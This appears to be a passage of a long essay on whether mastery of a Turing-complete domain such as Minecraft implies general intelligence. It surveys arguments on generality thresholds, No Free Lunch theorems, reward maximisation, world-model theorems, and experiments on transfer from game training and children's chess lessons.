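Yet the players in that construction don't need any skill, because the cards force every remaining move. The only difficult task is predicting how the game will end. The result also means that no program can play every position of Magic perfectly, but people can still win tournaments because their opponents can't play perfectly either.

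The Riftbound machine is even further from ordinary play. It takes five turns to prepare, and Dalaklis and Fields assume that the opponent will leave the builder's cards alone throughout. That assumption is fine for proving that the game can host a computation, but a competent opponent trying to win would have reason to disrupt the setup.

### The waterfall that plays chess

A defender of the argument could reply that the goals don't need to include every problem, because we could translate any real problem into a Minecraft goal already on the list. An agent that achieved that goal would also have solved the real problem. With this kind of reduction, the completeness claim would hold even for an ordinary set of goals.

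Whether such a reduction proves anything about a domain depends on whether the domain or the encoding does the computation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson discusses an argument from the philosophy of mind which, if it worked, would show that a waterfall can play chess. The water starts in one of a huge number of possible states, and the laws of physics take it to a corresponding final state. Suppose we label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position. Under this labeling, the waterfall turns positions into good moves. Philosophers such as John Searle concluded that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer, and so can't explain what makes something a mind.

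Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to play chess. They would have to convert the board position into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state back into a move. But to convert the final state into a good move, they must already know a good move, so the conversion does all the work of finding it and the water contributes nothing. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't, using similar time and memory. He hasn't proved this, but it is very hard to doubt.

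Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in identifying the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. A translator that may use polynomial time can solve any problem in P by itself, so every problem in P would count as one of the hardest. To avoid this, theorists usually give the translator much less power, commonly by limiting its working memory to around log n bits for an input of n bits, or about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Aaronson's lesson is that calling two computations equivalent means something only if the translator is too weak to solve either problem alone.

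Dalaklis and Fields rule out a similar cheat in their work on Riftbound by considering only strategies that depend on the state of the game. Otherwise, a player could privately work out whether some program halts and concede the game if it does. Predicting the result would then be as hard as the halting problem, but for reasons unrelated to the cards.

Redstone computers pass Aaronson's test because turning a chess program into an arrangement of torches and dust is tedious but mechanical, and someone who has never played chess could do it. The door that checks factors also passes, because its builder only has to know how to multiply. Yampolskiy's reduction to the Turing test passes as well, because the translator only copies the text of a problem into the conversation.

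Suppose a bakery is losing customers and its owner wants help from an agent that is very good at Minecraft but can't discuss bakeries. Someone has to find out why people stopped coming, decide which of the possible reasons matter, and represent the bread, the rent and the new supermarket in blocks. Once they have turned this into a Minecraft goal, the agent may only have to choose the best of six levers. Someone then has to translate the agent's choice back into advice about the bakery. In this case the translator has solved most of the problem, and the agent's success is no better evidence of business sense than the waterfall's moves are of skill at chess.

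The completeness claim would be interesting if a simple, mechanical procedure could turn ordinary real-world problems into ordinary Minecraft goals, but nobody has described one. The translation is easy for a problem already stated in exact terms, such as factoring, but stating most other problems in exact terms is a large part of solving them.

### The child with the locked computer

Even a good translation can be too slow to use. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes a hypothetical child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game. Although the computer is fast, her calculator performs only a couple of operations per second.

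Alexander was trying to explain why brains that can work out how to catch a ball are so bad at multiplication. Perhaps a person doing mental arithmetic, like the child, can use a powerful machine only through a very clumsy layer on top of it. The story also illustrates that being able to run any computation in an environment can be of little practical use.

A rough estimate of the slowdown needs two figures. Most redstone components work in steps of at least 0.1 seconds, which players call a redstone tick, so a signal can change about 10 times a second. A typical laptop processor runs at about 3 gigahertz, or 3 × 10⁹ cycles a second. The ratio is

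3 × 10⁹ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10⁸.

Redstone is therefore about 300 million times slower. This understates the gap, because it compares one step of a single redstone component with a full processor cycle, and a signal has to pass through many gates to complete even one addition. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier redstone processor built by sammyuri ran at one cycle per second. The laptop is 3 × 10⁹ times faster than that, so a job that takes the laptop one second would take the redstone processor about 95 years.

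Special software speeds the computer up, but not enough to make it practical. At 40,000 times normal speed, the 95 years would become about 21 hours. The Maryland course uses a modified version of Minecraft in which repeaters can have no delay, because complex circuits would otherwise be very slow. For the redstone language model, sammyuri strongly recommends trying a question on an emulator outside the game first.

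Slowing an algorithm by a fixed factor, even three billion, doesn't change whether it runs in polynomial time, but it can make the algorithm too slow to use. An agent that could solve problems outside the game only by building redstone computers would be useless for nearly all real work, and an agent that could solve them by thinking or by using an ordinary computer wouldn't need the redstone. A child who builds a redstone calculator must already know how binary addition works, and she could probably finish her sums sooner on paper.

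### When people can pose any problem

The argument does work if the goal distribution includes whatever problems people choose to pose and gives them enough weight that an agent must solve many of them to be generally competent. How much this requires of the agent depends on the form the problems take.

Suppose they are all locked doors that open when the player sets some levers correctly. To open one, the player must find inputs that switch on a circuit's output. This is essentially the logic problem that Cook proved NP-complete, so anything a fast circuit can check can become a door. But engineers already use programs called SAT solvers to search for such inputs when looking for faults in chip designs. A solver can often handle very large circuits without any information about the world. A specialist might therefore open a respectable share of the doors and still be unable to help the baker.

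An agent that could quickly open every door of reasonable size, however, would have an extraordinary ability. Aaronson quotes a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel pointed out that a machine that could find proofs of a given length quickly enough could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. But nearly all complexity theorists assume that no method is fast in every case, so an agent's score would depend on which doors it was given.

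If people can instead pose problems in ordinary language, the requirement is as broad as on the Minecraft server with free conversation, and no SAT solver can meet it. Chess would require just as much if players also had to answer any question their opponents asked between moves, even though nobody can build a computer out of chess pieces. Whether mastering a domain implies broad capability therefore depends on the goals, not on whether the environment can host a computer.

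Redstone is still useful for designing tests or training tasks for an agent. A designer can keep inventing puzzles indefinitely, and the game can check the answers. How much ability the agent needs depends on which puzzles the designer chooses.

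## Whether generality is a threshold an agent crosses

Knowing that a domain is Turing-complete doesn't help much in judging what skills a player needs, but some people apply the idea to the player instead. A system either can run every computation or can't. If general intelligence is also all-or-nothing, one sufficiently hard test might be enough to determine whether an agent has it.

### The case for a threshold

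Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defended this view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Some capacities are all or nothing. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't do what every system past that point can.
2. Humans can model any mathematical object. They can also compress many objects into a new one, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand all of it.
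3. An agent whose world is larger than its mind needs this capacity. It has to rely on summaries, and it can't know in advance what kinds of object they will contain. Knowing how atoms behave is little help with geopolitics.
4. So there is only one way to be generally capable, and a system either has it or doesn't.

The first step is an analogy, as Ruthenis acknowledges, and the third is weaker than it looks. A dog also lives in a world much larger than its mind, and it manages without being able to model markets or atoms. Ruthenis can fairly answer that dogs cope with only a few kinds of environment, but another agent might cope with ten or a thousand times as many and still not with all of them.

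The commenter cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what exactly the threshold was. Ruthenis replied that an agent needs Turing-completeness and also a way of planning that can use a new concept immediately, without practice. Someone who forgot everything about noughts and crosses, heard the rules again and had an hour to think before playing would probably notice that the centre square is valuable and comfortably beat a machine that moves at random. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is good.

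cfoster0 argued instead that any threshold is very low and that simple systems crossed it long ago, just as very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Programmers have had universal computers and planning algorithms for decades, and combining them produced no great leap. In cfoster0's view, humans stand apart because language lets them pool what they learn, so knowledge builds up over generations. Ruthenis answered that language and culture can't exist without the all-or-nothing ability, but cfoster0 saw no need to assume it.

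Ruthenis also argues that if human minds were merely broad rather than general, we should expect to see octopuses carrying out successful plans that we could never make sense of. Instead, people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing. cfoster0 attributes this to centuries of accumulated observation, since animals were baffling at first. The argument could also miss counterexamples, because people might mistake a process beyond human understanding for noise and never count it as something they had failed to explain.

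### Growing into generality

Ruthenis adds that a system may cross the threshold internally well before its abilities jump, which makes his theory more believable and much harder to test. The general part may have little computing power at first, or the system may seldom use it and mostly follow older habits. Humans with modern-sized brains, for example, hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built a city.

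A weakly general agent would look almost exactly like a large collection of special tricks. In Ruthenis's example, a language model is given "vulpnftj = -1" and correctly works out 3 + vulpnftj. The model has almost certainly never seen that variable name, so it has learned something new. But it may only have put a new name into a familiar template. In 2023 he thought language models did everything this way, with templates for whole fields such as philosophy and physics. He admitted that if a model has enough templates, it becomes very hard to find a problem that would distinguish it from a weakly general agent.

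### Goal-completeness

Liron Shapira, another writer on AI risk, places the threshold at goal-completeness, the ability to take any goal as input and act effectively towards it. A goal-complete AI could pursue any other AI's goal, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program.

Shapira's main comparison is with video games. In 1976 the arcade game Breakout ran on a circuit designed for that game alone. Within a few years, games were programs running on general-purpose chips, and microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes later switched to such chips too. Shapira argues that someone who understood Turing-completeness could have predicted this, because games, spreadsheets and oven timers all process information. Similarly, he expects goal-complete AI systems to replace specialised ones, because people use every tool to steer events towards something they want.

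The prediction has held up fairly well. The agents that killed the Ender Dragon and won NetHack in 2026 ran on language models that could also do many other things. Specialised designs survive where they are cheaper, as Shapira accepts, and Bitcoin miners still use chips that can do nothing but mine. But the history of chips is a poor guide to whether generality has a threshold. A general-purpose chip can run any program, within its memory limits, as soon as it is made, and no later chip is more universal. Language models, by contrast, took on more kinds of task with each generation.

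The definition also depends heavily on the word "effectively". An agent that acts at random forever will eventually achieve any goal that its actions can bring about, so without that word it would count as goal-complete. Shapira agrees that an agent that steers events very slowly or weakly is a degenerate case.

A system can be Turing-complete however slow it is. The redstone language model might take ten years to answer a question, but it is as much a computer as a laptop is. Goal-completeness, however, requires an agent to be effective, and an agent that takes ten years to make lunch is not effective at making lunch. Goal-completeness is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on the agent's speed, the share of goals it achieves and the resources it uses.

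Shapira's defence is that the agents we know of fall into two clusters. Humans can make useful plans for an enormous range of goals, unlike other animals and narrow programs. That reasonably describes the world before language models, but new agents can fall between the clusters. Shapira himself described GPT-4 as covering an unprecedentedly wide range of goals while still falling short of humans, which puts it between the two.

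### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the same universality to people. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can do what any other can, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

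Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations rather than to reach goals. In his view, a chess engine is almost the opposite of a general mind. Every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has focused the program more narrowly on moves that lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game.

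If Deutsch is right, training an agent until it achieves every goal on a list of Minecraft tasks would lead away from generality, which contradicts the teaching reading of the completeness claim. He says that programmers who want an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Language models pose a problem for this argument, because their developers trained them that way and they became broader. Deutsch could reply that they still don't think. But he doubts that anyone could devise a test for thinking, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against his view.

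Critics of both Deutsch and Ruthenis object that time and memory can't be set aside. A supercomputer might perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. Even someone who lived that long might follow every step without understanding what the calculation was for. Working memory also limits what a person can do, since they can only combine ideas they can hold in mind together. If ability depends on time and memory, it should vary smoothly between agents.

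The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast told Deutsch that 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which meant they couldn't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch's theory is consistent with these results if schooling or lack of interest explains the low scores. But then we could know that someone was a universal explainer and still have very little idea what they could do this year, which is what an employer, or anyone testing an AI system, wants to know.

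### Averaging over every goal

Goal-completeness also faces a mathematical objection. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (Wolpert and Macready, 1995) proved that all methods of searching for the best value of a function perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. According to the objection, if a goal is a function to maximise, no agent can beat chance on average across all goals, so none can be goal-complete.

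Suppose a panel has ten two-position levers, and each of the 1,024 possible settings lights up a different picture, assigned at random. An agent looking for one particular picture can only try settings until it appears. If it never repeats a setting, it will need 512.5 tries on average, whatever order it chooses. Even after seeing 500 other pictures, it can't predict which of the remaining settings lights up the one it wants. Byrnes (2022), in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, makes the same point with a function whose every output comes from a secret die roll.

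Now suppose each lever controls one light. The agent can pull each lever once to see what it does, then produce any picture on the eleventh try. Igel and Toussaint explain the difference with a sharper version of the theorem. All search methods perform equally well across a set of problems only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the outputs of any problem gives another problem in the set. Shuffling an orderly panel's pictures would nearly always make it disorderly, so one method can be better than another on orderly panels.

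The real world is much more like the orderly panel. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems mostly produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. Such data are very rare among all possible data. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. They also found that networks designed for one field, such as vision, could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, which would be surprising if every problem needed its own specialized model. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, sees the theorems as important mainly for studying cases where problems are not equally likely.

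Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well.

These replies deal with disorderly worlds, but a defender of the objection can say that even in an orderly world, somebody might want anything. The theorem doesn't quite fit Shapira's definition here, because it is about searchers that learn what a function rewards only by trying things, whereas Shapira's agent knows its goal from the start. An agent that understands the panel can produce any picture someone asks for, while one that sets the levers at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and this difference remains after averaging over all 1,024 goals.

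The objection is right that most conceivable goals are impossible to achieve. If a goal specifies the position of every atom in a city, a genius and a coin-tossing machine will both fail at it. "Any goal" therefore has to mean something like "any goal that a person might plausibly set", and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each of those goals, as with general competence in Minecraft.

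Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to support their preference for specialists. If an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. This is a good argument against an agent that does literally everything, but tasks overlap. The effort a child puts into learning to read helps with thousands of later tasks, so breadth may take much less energy than the argument implies.

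### What one hard domain could reveal

Showing that a system can simulate one universal Turing machine is enough to prove it Turing-complete. If generality works the same way, mastering a single domain could be enough to show that an agent is general. The domain would have to be one that no specialist could master. An agent that mastered it would have the general ability and could in time learn the other domains.

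People would still have to know that no specialist could master the domain, and they were wrong about that with chess. Suppose that one agent in ten is general and that 80% of general agents master the domain. If only 2% of specialists also master it, an agent that does so has about an 82% chance of being general. If 20% of specialists master it, the chance falls to about 31%. Ruthenis's caveat also means that a general agent might still be too weak to do much useful work, while the completeness claim is about what an agent can do now.

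If ability is graded, or consists of separate parts, success in a domain shows only the parts that the domain uses. If ordinary work drew on ten abilities and Minecraft exercised six of them, a person with those six would very likely have the other four, because human abilities tend to go together. Ruthenis (2025) complained in *A Bear Case* that language models don't follow this pattern and could be excellent at one task but bad at a very similar one, even when any human who could do the first could do the second. For agents like these, several moderately hard domains that exercise different abilities would be more informative than a single extremely hard one.

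### The forecasts and what happened

In 2023 Ruthenis expected that making language models bigger would not make them general, and that only a general system would contribute new results to research. He thought, for example, that a system able to invent a new field of mathematics would already have everything general intelligence needs, because inventing a field means handling unfamiliar abstractions. He thought a system that couldn't do this would not be much use. Two years later, in *A Bear Case*, he still expected language models to remain tools that made no discoveries on their own, but he added that if AI "solved" mathematics, his other predictions might no longer hold.

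Language models were advancing research by 2026. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's report that Anthropic's model Claude had solved an open problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls the most famous problem in mathematics.

Ruthenis predicted that there would be no new results, and a correct proof of an open problem is a new result, even if someone denies that it is a real contribution. De Toffoli and Duede offer a possible reason to deny it in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they argue that a proof should give people insight and understanding. Deutsch might agree, given how much weight he puts on explanation. Knuth, however, called the solution to his problem "nice" and praised its creativity.

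If only a general system can advance research, these models must have crossed the threshold. Ruthenis's caveat would explain why nobody noticed when they did. This reading keeps the idea of a threshold, but it means he was wrong that language models could not reach it. Anyone who accepts it must also explain what the models still lack. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The autumn's results have made his point about breakthroughs largely out of date, but learning from experience is one of the main abilities the threshold was supposed to bring.

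The other reading is that there was never a threshold. In the 2023 exchange, cfoster0 pointed out that people had once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all needed some core of generality, and that each had turned out to be possible without it. Research mathematics could turn out the same way. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, described AI as getting "gradually but relentlessly" more useful every month for years, as one would expect if abilities accumulate piece by piece.

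This second reading fits the record better, because the gains have been uneven. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. That would be an enormous range of work, but it would leave out the wedding speech and much of what managers do. Ruthenis predicted in 2025 that training would not carry over well from easily checked tasks to others, and successes in mathematics don't refute that, since a computer can check a proof.

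The first reading remains possible because a system could cross a threshold unnoticed and gain the resulting abilities slowly, which would fit almost any record of gradual progress. Ruthenis thought that detecting the crossing would require much better tools for examining what happens inside a model. Without them, the best evidence of a threshold would be a model that suddenly improved at many unrelated tasks at once, including ones nobody could write a test for.

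## Whether competence in a rich domain requires or teaches general ability

Even if generality has no threshold, a rich domain might force an agent to develop many abilities (the requirement reading of the completeness claim) or give it the chance to learn them (the teaching reading). The case for the requirement reading is mostly argument, plus one theorem. The evidence on the teaching reading comes from experiments, mostly in games far simpler than Minecraft.

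### One reward in a rich world

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a single reward is enough to drive an agent to acquire abilities as different as vision, memory and social skill, if the environment is complex enough. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, plan where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about where they are, because other squirrels steal them.

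The most extreme example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. It could start by searching a beach, but to collect more it would have to understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps build a company.

The paper hypothesises that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", whatever kind of agent maximises it. This is a claim about what competence requires. The paper separately conjectures that a powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment would in practice learn the abilities it repeatedly needs there, which is a claim about what the environment teaches. The paper gives no guarantee of how much experience this would take. Both claims differ from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling,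 2022) sets out the conditions under which that hypothesis holds.

The abilities a single reward requires depend on how high the standard is and on who else is in the world. Maximising the number of pebbles collected may well take a company, but one person can collect a bucketful. Squirrels avoid hunger reasonably well without language or engineering, although both would help. In single-player Minecraft, an agent rewarded for each diamond would need to dig well and stay alive, but would get no reward for bargaining. On a shared server, the best diamond collector might be whoever could recruit forty other players.

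Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls Silver and colleagues' argument circular because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that ability by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. The complaint is fair for the general statement, but not for the squirrel example, since it could have turned out that squirrels survive the winter without remembering where they buried anything.

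Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among actions that an agent already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned many Go skills from a single reward for winning. But its designers had supplied the rules and restricted it to legal moves, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions were allowed. This objection seems right, but it only counts against the claim that a rich domain teaches general ability. The domain might still require that ability, just as hunting moths in a dark cave might require a bat's abilities without teaching them to a mouse. A later reply, *Reward is not enough* (2022), makes the broader claim that reward maximisation is no help as a framework for studying intelligence.

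Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining everything an agent cares about into one number. Suppose a squirrel has three possible routines, which score 10 for food and 0 for safety, 0 for food and 10 for safety, and 4 for both. If its reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the squirrel will never choose the balanced routine, because one of the other two always earns at least 5. It would choose the balanced routine if the reward were the lower of the two scores. That reward is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted averages more than against single rewards.

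Vamplew and colleagues' point about new tasks matters more for the completeness claim. An agent that has only observed one reward has no basis for changing its behaviour when the reward changes. If it has only maximised diamonds, for example, it may know nothing about building haunted houses. They propose that the agent learn about several rewards at once, including ones it doesn't currently need. A single reward leads to general competence within a domain only if pursuing it keeps producing different subgoals.

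### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can extract this information from them, even if the agent has no separate part that makes predictions.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

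- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6.

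Minecraft's gravel shows how the extraction works. Digging up a block of gravel yields a piece of flint one time in ten. An observer who doesn't know this could learn it from a player who does:

1. The observer sets a goal that the player can meet in two ways. The player can turn left, dig 100 blocks of gravel and get at most r flints, or turn right, dig 100 blocks and get more than r.
2. When r is 5, the player turns right, because more than 5 flints will turn up about 94% of the time.
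3. When r is 15, the player turns left, because there will be 15 or fewer about 96% of the time.
4. The observer raises r one step at a time and notes where the player switches. A perfect player switches at 10, and 10 out of 100 is the chance of getting flint.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. A less competent player may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the theorem limits the error in the estimate to

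√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the flint, P is 0.1, and the largest possible errors, in percentage points, are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
| 10,001 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 may have as little as a tenth of the best possible chance of success. If it maintains that level on goals with ten thousand sub-goals, it must still have a fairly accurate model. But an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

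The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. For something that happens once in a thousand tries, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.5 allow an error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the probability. An agent within that limit could treat the event as impossible, and rare events were the problem with driverless cars.

Few real agents meet the condition on δ for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered models that were accurate on average, and the models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

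*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see everything, as long as δ is below a half. This has the seemingly absurd consequence that even an agent that can see nothing must contain a model of its world. This happens because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a blind agent needs no model.

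Minecraft fits the assumptions fairly well, at least for one player in a finite world. NetHack does not, because the agent can't return to life after dying.

The theorem supports the view that competence requires general ability, but only within the domain. An agent that meets its conditions in Minecraft must have a model of Minecraft. That model includes the chance that gravel drops flint and the speed at which lava flows, but nothing about why a bakery is losing customers. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

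Richens and colleagues point out another gap by comparing their theorem with an earlier result about agents that adapt to changed environments. Suppose a bell and a lamp always turn on at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly well knowing only that they go together, but if somebody cuts a wire, it needs to know which one controls the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Even an agent that could achieve every goal in Minecraft might fail if the rules changed, and it would have even more to learn in an office.

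A shared server would be different, because a model of it would have to predict what people say and do. The theorem doesn't strictly apply there, since people learn and their behaviour has no fixed probabilities. But an agent would probably still need to know a good deal about people to achieve long, varied goals among them.

### One world or an endless supply

Silver and colleagues think one rich environment is enough, since an animal meets new trees, injuries and droughts throughout its life. In 2019 Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later worked on DeepMind's SIMA 2, proposed a more ambitious approach called "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for better network designs and learning methods and also generate the environments in which to learn. His model is evolution on Earth, which kept creating new problems for existing creatures and is the only process known to have produced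 general intelligence.

Clune calls a search space "Darwin-complete" if it can produce any computable environment. The name echoes "Turing-complete", but it describes a space of environments rather than a single one. Computer code is an example, because a program can define any environment that a computer can simulate.

Minecraft also has a claim to being AI-complete, because a computer built from redstone could in principle run any other simulated world. But, as with the argument from Turing-completeness, the agent may never encounter those worlds, and nearly all computable environments are useless for learning because they are trivial, hopelessly difficult or pure noise.

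So the hard part is choosing environments, and Clune helped write an early program to choose them. POET (2019) generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, and kept new courses only if they were neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers. It also moved walkers between courses, in case a skill learned on one was useful on another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers that trained on them directly.

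*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tests a similar idea on models that predict sequences, without using any human data. A generator writes sequences for a learner to train on, and these become more structured as the generator develops. Sequences from later stages made the learner better at predicting text, audio and images it had never seen. The learner also improved on all six tests of whether it could infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. Models trained on sequences from random programs could not learn all six, although random programs can in principle produce any computable pattern, so the choice of sequences mattered in this experiment.

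An endless supply of worlds has a clear advantage over a single rich one, where an agent can rely on local facts such as Minecraft's floating trees. If the next world might be different, the agent has to find out what is true there, and getting better at that is a skill it can use anywhere. DeepMind tried a version of this in 2021 with XLand, where agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds. The agents could then make a decent attempt at games they had never played, including hide-and-seek, but all of those games were set in the same kind of world with the same physics.

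Minecraft is closer to one world than to many, because its rules stay the same across different terrain unless people write modifications or invent their own games inside it.

### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

Several recent experiments have trained language models on simple games and then tested them on other tasks. If only rich domains could teach general ability, this training should not help with those tasks.

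In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its only reward came at the end of the game and depended on whether it won or lost. The researchers compared each result with a running average for that game and that side, so that the model got less credit for winning from the stronger position. Without this correction, the model almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning.

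They then tested the models on eight sets of questions: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to predict text but had little further training. Its average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%.

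A model trained against a fixed opponent instead of itself won more and more games but improved less on the reasoning tests, apparently because it was learning that opponent's weaknesses. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits that carried over from the games to mathematics. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics answers late in training. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers.

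In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in pictures as well as text, on two tasks. One was to name the best and worst next moves from a position in the arcade game Snake, and the other was to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both, the model's average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on mathematics with pictures, from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on questions about scenes made of blocks.

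For a model trained on Snake alone, most of the gain in mathematics depended on hints in the game's instructions. The hints involved some mathematics, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances. The model's mathematics average rose to 49.4% with the hints but only to 48.0% without them, barely above the starting point. The gain on block scenes persisted without the hints.

By 2026, other researchers were studying which games and habits carry over best. *Stratagem* (2026) separates reasoning that applies elsewhere, such as listing every case and working out the payoff of each, from rules of thumb like betting on a king because kings usually win. *GameSmith* (2026) added 26 computer-generated games to SPIRAL's three to test whether the same amount of material would carry over better if it came from more kinds of game. A teacher model played the games, and smaller models learned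 from the records. Variety seemed to help in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, whose model had a higher overall average after training on both tasks than after training on either alone. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used logic puzzles instead of games. Given 32 attempts at each of a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model solved 16% of them at least once before the puzzle training and 36% afterwards.

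| Experiment | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight sets of questions | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Eight sets of questions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Eight sets of questions | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
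| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* | A model with 7 billion parameters | Very hard mathematics, 32 attempts | 16.0% | 36.0% |

### Chess lessons for children

Schools have long taught chess in the hope that it would make children better at mathematics. In 2016 the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies and found that children who had chess lessons did better overall than children who hadn't, by about a third of a standard deviation, and by slightly more in mathematics.

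Nearly all of those studies compared chess with ordinary school. Children may do better just because they get a new activity, an enthusiastic visitor and extra attention. Researchers can check for this with an active control group, which gets another new activity for the same amount of time.

Sala and Gobet ran two experiments comparing chess lessons with lessons in another board game. In the first, with 233 children, one group had 25 hours of chess, another learned draughts, and a third carried on as usual. The groups showed no significant difference in solving mathematics problems afterwards. The second experiment, with only 52 children and Go instead of draughts, found no significant difference either. A much larger trial in a hundred English primary schools had no active control group, which should have made it easier to find an effect, but a year after the lessons the chess players were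 no better at mathematics than the other children. Sala, Gobet and their colleagues later reported the same pattern for music lessons and memory training, with the benefits for unrelated skills shrinking to almost nothing when the control group also does something new.

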